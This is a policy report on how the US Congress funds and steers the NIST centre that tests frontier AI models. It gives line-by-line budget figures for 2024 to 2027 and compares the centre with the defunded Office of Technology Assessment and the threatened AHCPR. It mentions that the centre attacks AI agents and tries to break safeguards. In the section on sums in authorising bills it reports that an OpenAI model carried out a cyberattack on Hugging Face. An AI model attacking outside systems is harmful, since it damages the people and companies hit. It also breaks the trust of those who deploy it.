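# How legislatures control AI evaluation bodies through their budgets

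## How money reaches a government body that tests AI

The United States government tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff assess what a model can do and what risks it poses. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Department of Commerce, and depends on money that Congress votes each year. Congress can raise or cut that money, forbid certain uses of it, attach instructions to it, and require the centre to get its approval before changing plans. How far a legislature can steer an evaluator (a government body that tests AI systems and reports on them) depends largely on how the evaluator receives its money.

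NIST (2026) described the centre's testing in slides for its outside advisory committee. Staff measure models' general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. They also check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. For this work, the centre chairs a taskforce that includes the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. Staff examine Chinese models soon after release. They also attack AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to learn how easily an outsider can hijack them.

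Companies take part voluntarily. Under memoranda of understanding, frontier developers give the centre privileged access to models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards. An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this approach. It directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access, and it ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Because the centre cannot compel companies to take part, it needs skilled testers, secure computers and quick results to make participation worth their time. The appropriation pays for these, so money probably matters more to this centre than to a regulator that can issue orders.

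The unit has had three names, and no act of Congress created or renamed it. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The present name dates from autumn 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that in September President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name appeared by 12 October in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

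### From request to spending

Article I of the Constitution allows money to be drawn from the Treasury only under an appropriation, which is a law that lets an agency commit public money up to a set amount and for a set purpose. Congress writes these laws for a fiscal year that runs from 1 October to 30 September, and divides the money into accounts. The centre has no account of its own. Its money is part of NIST's research account, formally called Scientific and Technical Research and Services, in the yearly bill for Commerce, Justice and Science (CJS).

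NIST starts planning the centre's funding more than a year before the fiscal year begins. It sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends a combined request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB changes the figures and sends them back. OMB's rules keep these drafts confidential, so an outsider who sees a low figure cannot tell whether the centre's managers asked for little or the White House cut a larger request.

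The first public funding figure is the request in the President's budget. For fiscal 2027, the President requested $729 million for NIST's research account, against $1,249 million enacted the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That would be a cut of about 42 percent. Congress may follow the request, ignore it or do the opposite.

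The work then passes to the House and Senate appropriations committees and their CJS subcommittees. Twenty-six companies, universities and advocacy groups asked for more money for NIST and the centre in an April 2026 letter to U.S. House members. They addressed it to Tom Cole and Rosa DeLauro, the chair and senior Democrat of the full House committee, and to Hal Rogers and Grace Meng, who hold the same positions on the subcommittee. That list is a fair guide to who makes the decision in the House. The full committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026).

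The figure for the centre appeared in a separate document, the House Appropriations Committee's report *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The committee recommended $1 billion for the research account, well above the President's figure, and "up to $15,000,000" for the centre. NIST would also have to fund a grant programme on the security of AI chips from the centre's money.

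For fiscal 2026, the Senate committee issued its own report, *Senate Report 119-44* (2025), in July 2025. Negotiators for the two chambers then agreed on a single bill and wrote an explanatory statement for it, and the President signed the act on 23 January 2026. The text of that statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, lists $1,249 million for the research account. Of that, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the centre.

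"No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST would have broken the first instruction by spending only $50 million on AI. It could have given the centre $6 million and still followed the second, because "up to" sets only a maximum.

The statement gets its authority from section 4 of the act, which gives it the same effect, for allocating funds and carrying out the act, as a statement agreed by a formal House–Senate conference. The negotiators gave the earlier House and Senate reports the same weight as the statement wherever neither the statement nor the act contradicted them. An instruction that one committee drafted in July can therefore reach the centre in January without appearing in the text of the law.

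After the centre's funding is enacted, the White House budget office apportions the money, releasing it by period or by project. Each agency head also signs a spending plan, which shows how the agency will divide its money, and sends it to the appropriations committees within 45 days of enactment. For fiscal 2026, the deadline was 9 March. NIST can start the year's new plans only after both steps, and it then commits the money by hiring people and signing contracts. If it later wants to move funds between activities within the account, which is known as reprogramming, it has to go back to the committees.

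### Money without a founding law

A federal programme usually depends on two kinds of law. An authorisation creates a body or programme and may state how much Congress could spend on it, but the money comes from an appropriation. Different members of Congress write the two kinds of law. The House Science Committee handles authorisations for NIST, but has no power to appropriate the money.

The American centre has run on annual appropriations without its own authorisation. This is lawful because NIST has a founding statute and, since the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, legal duties in AI measurement. Congress funds NIST's research, and the Commerce Department decides which unit does the work and can later change that decision.

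Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to close the gap with a bill that would establish the centre by law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. The House Science Committee voted for it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. In November, a broader AI bill that he co-wrote included $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and House Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress convened on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

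The centre would not receive any of these sums just because such a bill became law. Appropriators could still provide $10 million, or nothing. A claim that Congress is giving the centre $100 million may therefore be wrong if the figure comes from a law that only authorizes spending.

With a statute in place, a Commerce Secretary could not abolish the centre by reorganisation, and ending it outright would take another act. Obernolte argued at a hearing that it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed that putting the centre into law was important, MeriTalk reported. The statute would also restrict the centre in some ways. The June bill capped the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, and Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too.

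### The levers

Most simply, Congress can control a programme by raising or cutting its funding, or by leaving the programme out of the appropriations act. It can also control how the money is used through a rider, a provision in the act that forbids spending on a purpose or sets a condition on it. Riders typically open with "none of the funds". The House Appropriations Committee used riders in its fiscal 2027 bill against several firearms rules, including one on pistol braces. Such a rider leaves the rule in force but removes the money to enforce it.

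Report language means instructions in a committee report or explanatory statement, outside the text of the law. For fiscal 2026, Congress used it to shape what NIST tests. It adopted a House direction on evaluating Chinese and American AI capabilities and Senate directions on evaluating AI models, including foreign ones.

An agency also needs prior approval from both appropriations committees to cut or reprogram an activity that Congress named in the fiscal 2026 statement. If the committees disagree and cannot resolve their differences, the request fails. For fiscal 2027, the House committee's list of changes that require 30 days' notice even includes renaming an office.

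Money can also arrive late. The President signed the CJS act for fiscal 2026 nearly four months into the fiscal year. During such gaps, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually near the previous year's rate. A unit that had planned to grow must then wait. The executive can also delay or refuse to spend what Congress has provided, which is called impoundment.

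A large agency with its own account can absorb much of this, but the centre cannot, because it is small and funded from within NIST's research account. Its $10 million ceiling came to 0.8 percent of that account. When Congress cuts the account, NIST's managers have to protect the programmes that have a funding floor, so the savings tend to come from those that have only a ceiling, including the centre. The centre also has no obvious second source of income. In the same act, user fees cover the Patent and Trademark Office's whole appropriation, but nothing in the voluntary testing agreements that NIST describes would bring in money on that scale.

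The House list for fiscal 2027 includes even small adjustments: any increase in a programme of more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, and any reduction of 5 percent. For a $10 million unit, both thresholds are $500,000, perhaps the yearly cost of two or three senior specialists. Because no statute protects the centre, a single sentence in a report can change its work, whereas an established agency might point to duties that Congress has written into law.

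### Accountability and pressure

The case for this control begins with the Constitution. Evaluators are unelected, they spend public money, and their findings can affect national security and the fortunes of large companies. The members who approve the money answer to voters, so they need a way to find out what it paid for. The House Appropriations Committee describes reprogramming as comity between the branches, in which agencies get flexibility and respect Congress's priorities in return. The committee warns that if agencies don't respect those priorities, it may write the details into law and take the flexibility away.

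A legislature can also use its control of the budget to protect an evaluator from the executive. By November 2026, officials at the US centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that its findings might be altered or muted, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Congress had by then begun to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its test reports, and a legislature that controls the budget is better placed to insist on an answer.

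The argument against budget control is that few people exercise it, and largely out of public view. Members vote on a whole bill, not separately on the sentence in the explanatory statement about what NIST should test. A subcommittee chair may not know whether a test for biological risk is sound, but can still cause trouble for the unit that ran it. Staff who know the chair's views, and know the next budget is a few months away, may soften a finding without being asked or threatened, and an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

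How serious this objection is depends on what the members ask for. The fiscal 2026 directions concern which models NIST should examine, which is ordinary oversight in a way that dictating the results would not be. But the choice of models can still skew the published record. If Congress directs a small unit to test Chinese models and provides too little money to test American ones as thoroughly, the record will overemphasize Chinese weaknesses even if every result is correct.

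The people who make these choices will change in January 2027, when Democrats take over the chairs of the appropriations committees and the two CJS subcommittees. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

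## The American centre's budget from 2024 to 2027, line by line

The centre received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That figure is hard to confirm in the text of the law because Congress funds NIST by account. The paragraph on NIST's research account in the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House bill for fiscal 2027, does not mention the centre. To find the centre's money, a reader has to start with the research account, subtract what Congress has promised to outside recipients, find the part that NIST spends on AI, and then look for the centre's share.

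### The centre's money from 2024 to 2026

In fiscal 2024, the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. Congress passed none of its regular funding bills for fiscal 2025, and agencies ran on a continuing resolution all year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). Continuing resolutions usually come without a new explanatory statement, so NIST's spending plan is a better place to look for the centre's 2025 share than anything Congress wrote.

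The 2025 continuing resolution did make one change that affects later comparisons. It removed money for directed projects, or earmarks, from several accounts in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress had set aside this money in 2024 for outside recipients that it named. NIST had no directed projects in 2025.

For fiscal 2026 Congress again wrote an explanatory statement, which set a floor of $55 million for AI work at NIST and a ceiling of $10 million for the centre. According to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, the $10 million is "to expand" NIST's AI work through the centre. The floor covers NIST's AI work as a whole and does not guarantee the centre any money.

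People who quote these figures often overlook whether each is a minimum or a maximum. ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that the bill allotted "up to $55 million" to NIST's AI work, but $55 million was the minimum. The April 2026 letter to U.S. House members described the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre. NIST may well have given the centre the full amount, but the statement permitted this without requiring it.

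Congress would have to use different wording to guarantee the money. The House bill for 2027 sets a minimum for enforcing trade duties against China ("not less than $16,400,000") and a maximum for NIST's official receptions ("not to exceed $5,000"). It also states that "$175,000,000 shall be for" the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advises small manufacturers, which normally means NIST must spend exactly that amount. All three provisions are in the bill itself, whereas the centre's $10 million appears only in the accompanying statement.

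Two sources give slightly different figures for 2026. In budget slides dated 16 June, NIST (2026) put the centre's existing funding at $11.0 million, $1 million above the ceiling. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, put NIST's AI total for the year at $56.0 million, $1 million above the floor.

The $56.0 million meets the requirement of "no less than" $55 million. The $11.0 million is above the "up to" $10 million ceiling but may not breach it, because Congress set the ceiling on money to expand AI work through the centre, and NIST may be counting some staff or projects it was already paying for. The slides contain no explanation for the extra $1 million. The difference matters mainly because NIST measures the 2027 increase from $11.0 million, while most press reports start from $10 million.

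### A 60 percent rise that missed the laboratories

NIST's total budget rose by about 60 percent in fiscal 2026, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented this as a rejection of the administration's proposed cuts, and said that $1.25 billion of it would spur research in fields such as AI and quantum information science. Yet NIST's laboratory programmes, which include the centre, received less than in 2025. NIST's slides give the breakdown, in millions of dollars:

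| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research account | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |
| of which laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| of which directed projects | 0.0 | 405.3 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Industrial services account | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction account | 87.8 | 385.9 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| of which directed projects | 0.0 | 257.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
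| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| NIST total without directed projects | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

Directed projects account for $663.2 million of the $690.1 million increase in 2026. The percentage increase looks so large partly because there were no directed projects in 2025. Without directed projects, NIST's budget grew by about 2 percent. Money for NIST's own construction and maintenance rose by $40.2 million, while laboratory money fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6 percent before inflation.

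The larger total correctly includes the project money, which passes through NIST's accounts, but NIST cannot spend that money on testing AI models. Projects in the 2026 budget include the University of Kansas Cancer Center, a research building at the University of Kentucky and a research facility at an estuary reserve, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. The House bill for 2027 would forbid NIST to transfer money from the projects listed in the bill to any other purpose.

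The total without directed projects (earmarks) is the better measure of what NIST itself can do. The American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), leaves earmarks out unless otherwise noted.

Directed projects also make the President's 2027 request look harsher than it is. The request would cut $520.0 million from the research account, but $405.3 million of that is money for the 2026 projects, which the administration treats as one-time spending. The laboratories would lose the other $114.7 million, about 14 percent. That is a serious cut for a research organisation, though a third of the size that the account total suggests.

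### The 2027 request: $27 million or $28 million

Within this smaller laboratory budget, the administration asked for much more money for the centre. NIST's spending on AI would rise from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, according to the House Science Committee's paper. Spending on quantum research would fall by $28.0 million, to $62.0 million, and spending on biotechnology and biomanufacturing by $19.0 million, to $38.0 million. The administration evidently wanted the centre to grow even at the expense of other fields it counts as critical technologies.

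For the same request, NIST's slides show the centre's budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, while the House Science Committee gives a new total of about $27 million. The totals differ because NIST adds the full $17.0 million increase for AI to the centre's $11.0 million, while the committee adds only the $16.053 million for new work at the centre. The remaining $0.947 million is for adjustments to the existing base. Budget offices use such adjustments to cover the rising cost of work already under way, such as pay increases.

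The lower figure is probably closer, because the adjustment applies to all of NIST's AI work and the centre makes up only about a fifth of that. If NIST divided the $0.947 million in proportion, the centre would get just under $0.2 million, for a total of $27.2 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists programme increases and adjustments to the base in separate exhibits.

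The increase also includes about $11 million for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." A reader who mistook that $11 million for the centre's existing budget would add the $5 million and get a total of $16 million, far below the real request.

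The $5 million item also ties testing money to a political aim, protecting American values. A finding about whether a model does this is much easier to dispute than one about whether it can help someone write malicious code. Congress could fund the increase without endorsing that aim, but it would have to say so, because otherwise NIST's budget submission would be the only detailed account of what the money was for.

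### What the House and Senate proposed

The House committee's bill provides $1.0 billion for the research account, more than the President requested, but reserves $274,567,600 of it for directed projects. That leaves $725.4 million for the laboratories, $3.8 million less than the President requested. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats made the same subtraction in their summary and put the laboratories' cut at $119 million compared with 2026.

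The House bill would give NIST $445.8 million more than the President requested, but it includes almost exactly the cut he proposed for NIST's laboratories. The entire $445.8 million comes from the directed projects and the $175 million for the manufacturing partnership, which the President wanted to end.

The House committee's $15 million ceiling for the centre is 50 percent higher than the 2026 ceiling, but little more than half of what the administration requested. The new grants on AI chip security would also come out of it. If those grants took $5 million, the centre would have at most $10 million for everything else, the same as its 2026 ceiling. NIST's managers would also have a reason to stay well below the ceiling, because the laboratories' overall funding would fall by 14 percent.

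The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill and explanatory statement on 12 November. The bill text is labelled a draft for markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among several fields the money would support, but has no separate figure for the centre.

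That $1.1 billion is hard to compare with other budgets without knowing how much of it is for directed projects. NIST would have about 7 percent less than its comparable 2026 budget of $1,183.9 million if the total includes no directed projects, and about 24 percent less for its own work if it includes $200 million of them. The breakdown should be in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, whose opening summary expresses general support for AI research at NIST and two other agencies. The relevant entries under NIST's research account would be a line for directed projects and any sentence that names the centre with "up to", "no less than" or "shall be for" beside a sum.

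None of these 2027 figures had become law by early December. The fiscal year began on 1 October without any regular appropriations acts, and a stopgap runs until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The House and Senate still have to agree on the figures, and the centre's final amount could fall outside the range the committees have proposed.

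### The sums in authorising bills

Representative Obernolte's June bill, which the House Science Committee lists as the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would authorise $20 million a year. His withdrawn amendment and the broader AI bill of November both put the sum at $100 million.

The $20 million that the committee would authorise is twice the centre's ceiling for 2026 but less than the $27 million in the President's request. Opponents of a larger appropriation could later cite the authorised amount as the level that Congress had judged sufficient. The committee seems to have seen $20 million as provisional. Roll Call reported that the committee put off possible changes to the funding level when it advanced the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that she would have supported the $100 million amendment and wanted to work with the chairman on the right number.

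Obernolte returned to the subject on 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, testified before the committee. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent the centre's mission was, and that the centre would turn out to need "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. Kratsios agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" but named no sum.

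His explanation was mostly about recruitment. The experts who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector, he said, so the centre needs to attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government service. This is a good argument for more money, but it doesn't show that $100 million is the right amount. Neither Kratsios nor Obernolte said how many testers the centre needs, how many models they should examine or how much computing each examination requires.

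### What the money would buy

A rough way to compare the competing sums is to assume that one specialist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, and that the centre spends half of its budget on staff, 30 percent on computing, and 20 percent on contracts, secure facilities and travel. The staff share is broadly consistent with the 2027 request, in which NIST asked for 34 new posts for AI work. If all of them went to the centre, they would cost $8.5 million at $250,000 each, or 53 percent of the $16.053 million for new work.

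If an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent, running one all year would cost about $26,000. At that rate, a thorough evaluation of one model would cost about $500,000 in computing if it occupied 500 chips for two weeks.

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Specialists | Chips running all year | Thorough evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Ceiling for 2026 | 20 | 110 | 6 |
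| $15 million | House committee's ceiling for 2027 | 30 | 170 | 9 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 40 | 230 | 12 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 54 | 310 | 16 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's amendment | 200 | 1,140 | 60 |

The last two columns show alternative uses of the same computing money. The $15 million row leaves out the chip-security grants, and including them would lower every number in that row.

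These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If a specialist costs $400,000, the $10 million budget pays for 12 people instead of 20. Computing needs vary even more. The centre may need few chips of its own when a company lets it test a model on the company's machines. It needs many more to run a large Chinese model it has downloaded, or to let AI agents work for days on a difficult hacking task. Some costs, such as a secure room for classified work, are about the same for 20 people as for 50, so a small centre probably has less left for testing than the table implies.

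Even so, the calculation suggests that $10 million is very little for the centre's work. Twenty people would have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, agent security and the general abilities of new models, while also dealing with companies and other agencies. A few resignations could end work in one of those areas. With $27 million, the centre could assign about ten people to each area and have some staff left over.

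The case for going straight to $100 million is weaker, because the centre would need about ten times its present staff. It probably could not hire 180 more specialists in a year, given the difficulty Kratsios described. At first, much of the money would go to computing and outside contractors, or remain unspent. NIST could keep what it did not use, since the House bill makes the research account available "until expended". Raising the budget to $100 million over three or four years might be more sensible, with the centre reporting each year how many models it had tested and which it could not test.

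If Congress gave NIST's laboratories the $725.4 million in the House bill and NIST spent $100 million of it on the centre, $625.4 million would remain for the laboratories' other work. That work had about $833 million in 2026, so it would lose a quarter of its funding. Appropriators who want a centre of that size will almost certainly have to enlarge NIST's research account and give the increase to the laboratories instead of to more directed projects.

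## Raising, cutting or ending an agency's money

Congress can change what an agency does by changing how much money it gets, but a cut rarely reduces the agency's work by the same proportion. Part of an evaluator's budget pays for secure rooms, management, lawyers and security staff, which cost about the same whether it tests for two dangers or five. A cut therefore falls mostly on testing.

Suppose an evaluator has $15 million a year. Fixed costs take $5 million, and the other $10 million pays for four testing teams, one each for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the hijacking of AI agents. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to give the American centre more money, puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. If a team needs at least six specialists to do useful work, the smallest useful team costs $2.1 million a year.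 A 20 percent budget cut would take $3 million and leave $7 million for testing, enough for three such teams but not four. The evaluator would have to drop a subject or keep all four teams with some too small to do useful work.

When an agency's budget is cut, its managers usually decide what to give up. They can stop renting computer chips quickly, but dismissing staff takes months, so a sudden cut may leave specialists with too little computing to test a model thoroughly. Managers also have good reason to protect any work that Congress has named. The Institute for Progress estimates that with $26 million a year, the American centre could test new models for the gravest risks, but would have few people to work with industry and could not turn lessons from AI incidents into standards. It estimates that doing everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigned to the centre would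 take $84 million. The institute signed the April letter asking appropriators for more money, so its totals may be too high, but its account of which work would go first is probably more reliable.

A budget can also shrink without a vote to cut it. The centre received a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for computing projects. By the institute's count, the centre had about $15 million in 2026, including the $10 million that Congress allowed. If Congress allowed the same amount in 2027 and nothing replaced the loan, the centre's budget would fall by a third. The House committee's $15 million ceiling would only keep the budget at about its 2026 level.

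Congress also gains influence over an agency by raising its budget. It usually provides new money for a particular purpose, and the jobs of the people hired with that money depend on next year's bill. An agency that has just doubled in size therefore has more to lose by offending the committee than one that hasn't grown.

Even a threatened cut can change an agency's work. Specialists with other job offers may leave when they hear of it, and managers may drop the work that prompted it. Suppose a disputed line of testing takes up 5 percent of the budget, and managers think continuing it adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing the whole budget. Dropping the work costs 5 percent for certain, which is less than the average loss of about 10 percent from keeping it. A manager who wants only to protect the agency's size will drop it, and the appropriations act will not show that the threat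 had any effect.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give members advice on technology from outside the executive branch. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, last updated in 2020. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board that set its policies. OTA's staff laid out the options on a question without recommending one.

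OTA's budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143. Higher counts, such as the "around 200" given by the Foundation for American Innovation, probably include contractors.

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds Congress's own agencies, left the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) out of the fiscal 1996 spending bill. He conceded that it had done good work, but argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could do the same job.

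Other critics complained that OTA was slow and that some of its reports arrived after Congress had decided. Some Republicans also thought it was biased. In the 1980s OTA had doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles would work. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of trying to discredit the plan, though it also praised OTA's quality control.

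OTA had defenders in both parties. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, said that objective scientific advice could save the government "millions and billions". Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, argued that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that Congress's other agencies faced their own cuts and would struggle to take on OTA's work. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on Packard's subcommittee, pointed out that the bill was already below its spending limit by $26 million, a sum larger than OTA's entire budget.

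Fazio proposed an amendment to save OTA, and Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered a cheaper version that would give it $15 million and move it into the Library of Congress. The votes went as follows:

| Date in 1995 | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House | Replace Fazio's plan with Houghton's | 228 | 201 |
| 21 June | House | Add Houghton's plan to the bill | 213 | 214 |
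| 22 June | House | Add Houghton's plan to the bill, second vote | 220 | 204 |
| 20 July | Senate | Keep OTA's functions, with $15 million | 45 | 54 |

House leaders agreed to the second vote after Democrats complained that the chair had closed the first while two of their members were still trying to vote. The Congressional Research Service wrote that Houghton's plan did not pass, but the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) lists the 220 members who voted for it.

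Negotiators from the two chambers still dropped OTA's funding on 27 July, Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) had explained that the negotiators would probably have the last word, because each chamber could only accept or reject their version whole, and members were unlikely to defeat a $2.2 billion bill over $15 million. All but one of the Republicans expected to take part in the negotiations seemed to oppose keeping OTA.

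Once the committee had left OTA out of the bill, OTA's supporters also had to find money for it elsewhere. Houghton's plan took $16.5 million from the Library of Congress, and Packard warned that the library would have to stop a quarter of its cataloguing of new holdings. Some members who supported OTA may have cared more about the library. The American centre's sum appears only in the explanatory statement, so to save it on the House floor, its supporters would have to write the centre into the bill before finding money for it.

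It is hard to show that any particular finding led Congress to end OTA's funding. OTA's $22 million budget equalled about a tenth of the $200 million that the Senate bill saved compared with the year before, though it was only about 1 percent of the spending in the bill, and *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving "largely symbolic". The House also cut its own committee staff by a third, according to the Congressional Record (1995) for 6 September, so Republicans were plainly willing to cut more than an office they distrusted. The dispute over missile defence probably left OTA with fewer Republican supporters, but Congress kept funding it for another decade.

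### Closed without repeal

The final bill included $6,115,000 to close OTA, pay severance and dispose of its property. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still exists in law, with a board and the power to demand information from federal agencies. To reopen it, Congress would have to fund it and appoint the board and an advisory council.

The House tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 2019 by including $6.0 million for the office in its bill for fiscal 2020. After inflation, that was less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget, and the final act gave it no money. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study lawmakers' need for scientific advice, but the Academy did not evaluate reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the Academy's panel, told Congress he doubted that members would sustain a revived office after choosing for 25 years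 not to have one.

GAO gradually took over part of OTA's work. Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment in fiscal 2002, and GAO published a report on biometric border checks in November 2002. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. OTA's total of 750 includes many shorter papers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but GAO was clearly doing much less. In 2019, more than twenty years after OTA closed, GAO created a science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff.

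The bills that would write the American centre into law would not stop Congress from defunding it in the same way. Repealing a law takes a majority in both chambers and usually the President's signature, but one chamber may be able to deny funding just by holding out in the negotiations. If the statute survived, the centre would be easier to reopen, but its specialists would by then have found other jobs.

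### The back-pain guideline

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) came close to losing its funding in the same year as OTA. Congress created it in 1989 as the government's focal point for research on which medical treatments work (Jaggar 1995, *Practice Guidelines*, GAO testimony to a House subcommittee). The agency met little opposition at first, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins 2003). It paid for 20 research teams to compare treatments for conditions such as back pain, heart attacks and breast cancer, and it convened panels of experts to write guidelines for doctors.

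In December 1994 one of these panels published a guideline on acute low back pain in which it questioned the value of surgery for most patients. The guideline threatened surgeons' incomes, because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, might restrict payment for back operations and private insurers might do the same. Many surgeons wrote to Congress to say the panel was biased. One of them founded a group that lobbied against the whole agency, and a maker of screws for spinal surgery sued to stop publication. The North American Spine Society, the surgeons' main professional body, attacked the panel's methods.

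By May 1995, the Senate's budget committee wanted to cut AHCPR's budget by three-quarters, and its House counterpart wanted to close the agency, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1995) for 25 May. In late June, Congress's overall budget plan still assumed that AHCPR would close, as HBW Insight's *FDA's FY 1996 spending bill passes unamended by House panel* noted.

AHCPR survived, but its budget fell from about $160 million in fiscal 1995 to about $125 million in 1996, a cut of roughly a fifth. Managed Care (1999), a trade magazine, later wrote that Congress had "slashed" the budget "in half", which seems too high. After the cut, the agency stopped issuing guidelines and left that work to medical societies and other groups.

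In 1999 Congress voted by a large majority to reauthorise AHCPR and rename it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The new name dropped the word "policy", which had helped opponents argue that the agency was trying to tell doctors what to do. California Healthline's *AHCPR* reports that the House version of the bill also directed the agency towards working with the private sector.

These changes, including giving up guidelines, did not end the threats to the agency's funding. House appropriators voted to terminate the renamed agency in 2012, as The Century Foundation reported. In 2015 a House panel tried again, while the Senate committee proposed a cut of about 35 percent, according to G2 Intelligence's *AHRQ Funding Cuts Threaten Evidenced-Based Testing Advances*. The agency survived both attempts.

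### Surgeons or budget cutters?

The best-known account blames the surgeons. *The messenger under attack* (Deyo, Psaty and colleagues, 1997) presented the episode as intimidation of researchers by a special-interest group. Richard Deyo had led back-pain research that AHCPR funded, so he knew the dispute at first hand but was also a party to it. Gray, Gusmano and Collins, quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, also described an association of back surgeons trying to get the agency defunded. California Healthline was more cautious, writing only that "some say" the House acted at the surgeons' behest.

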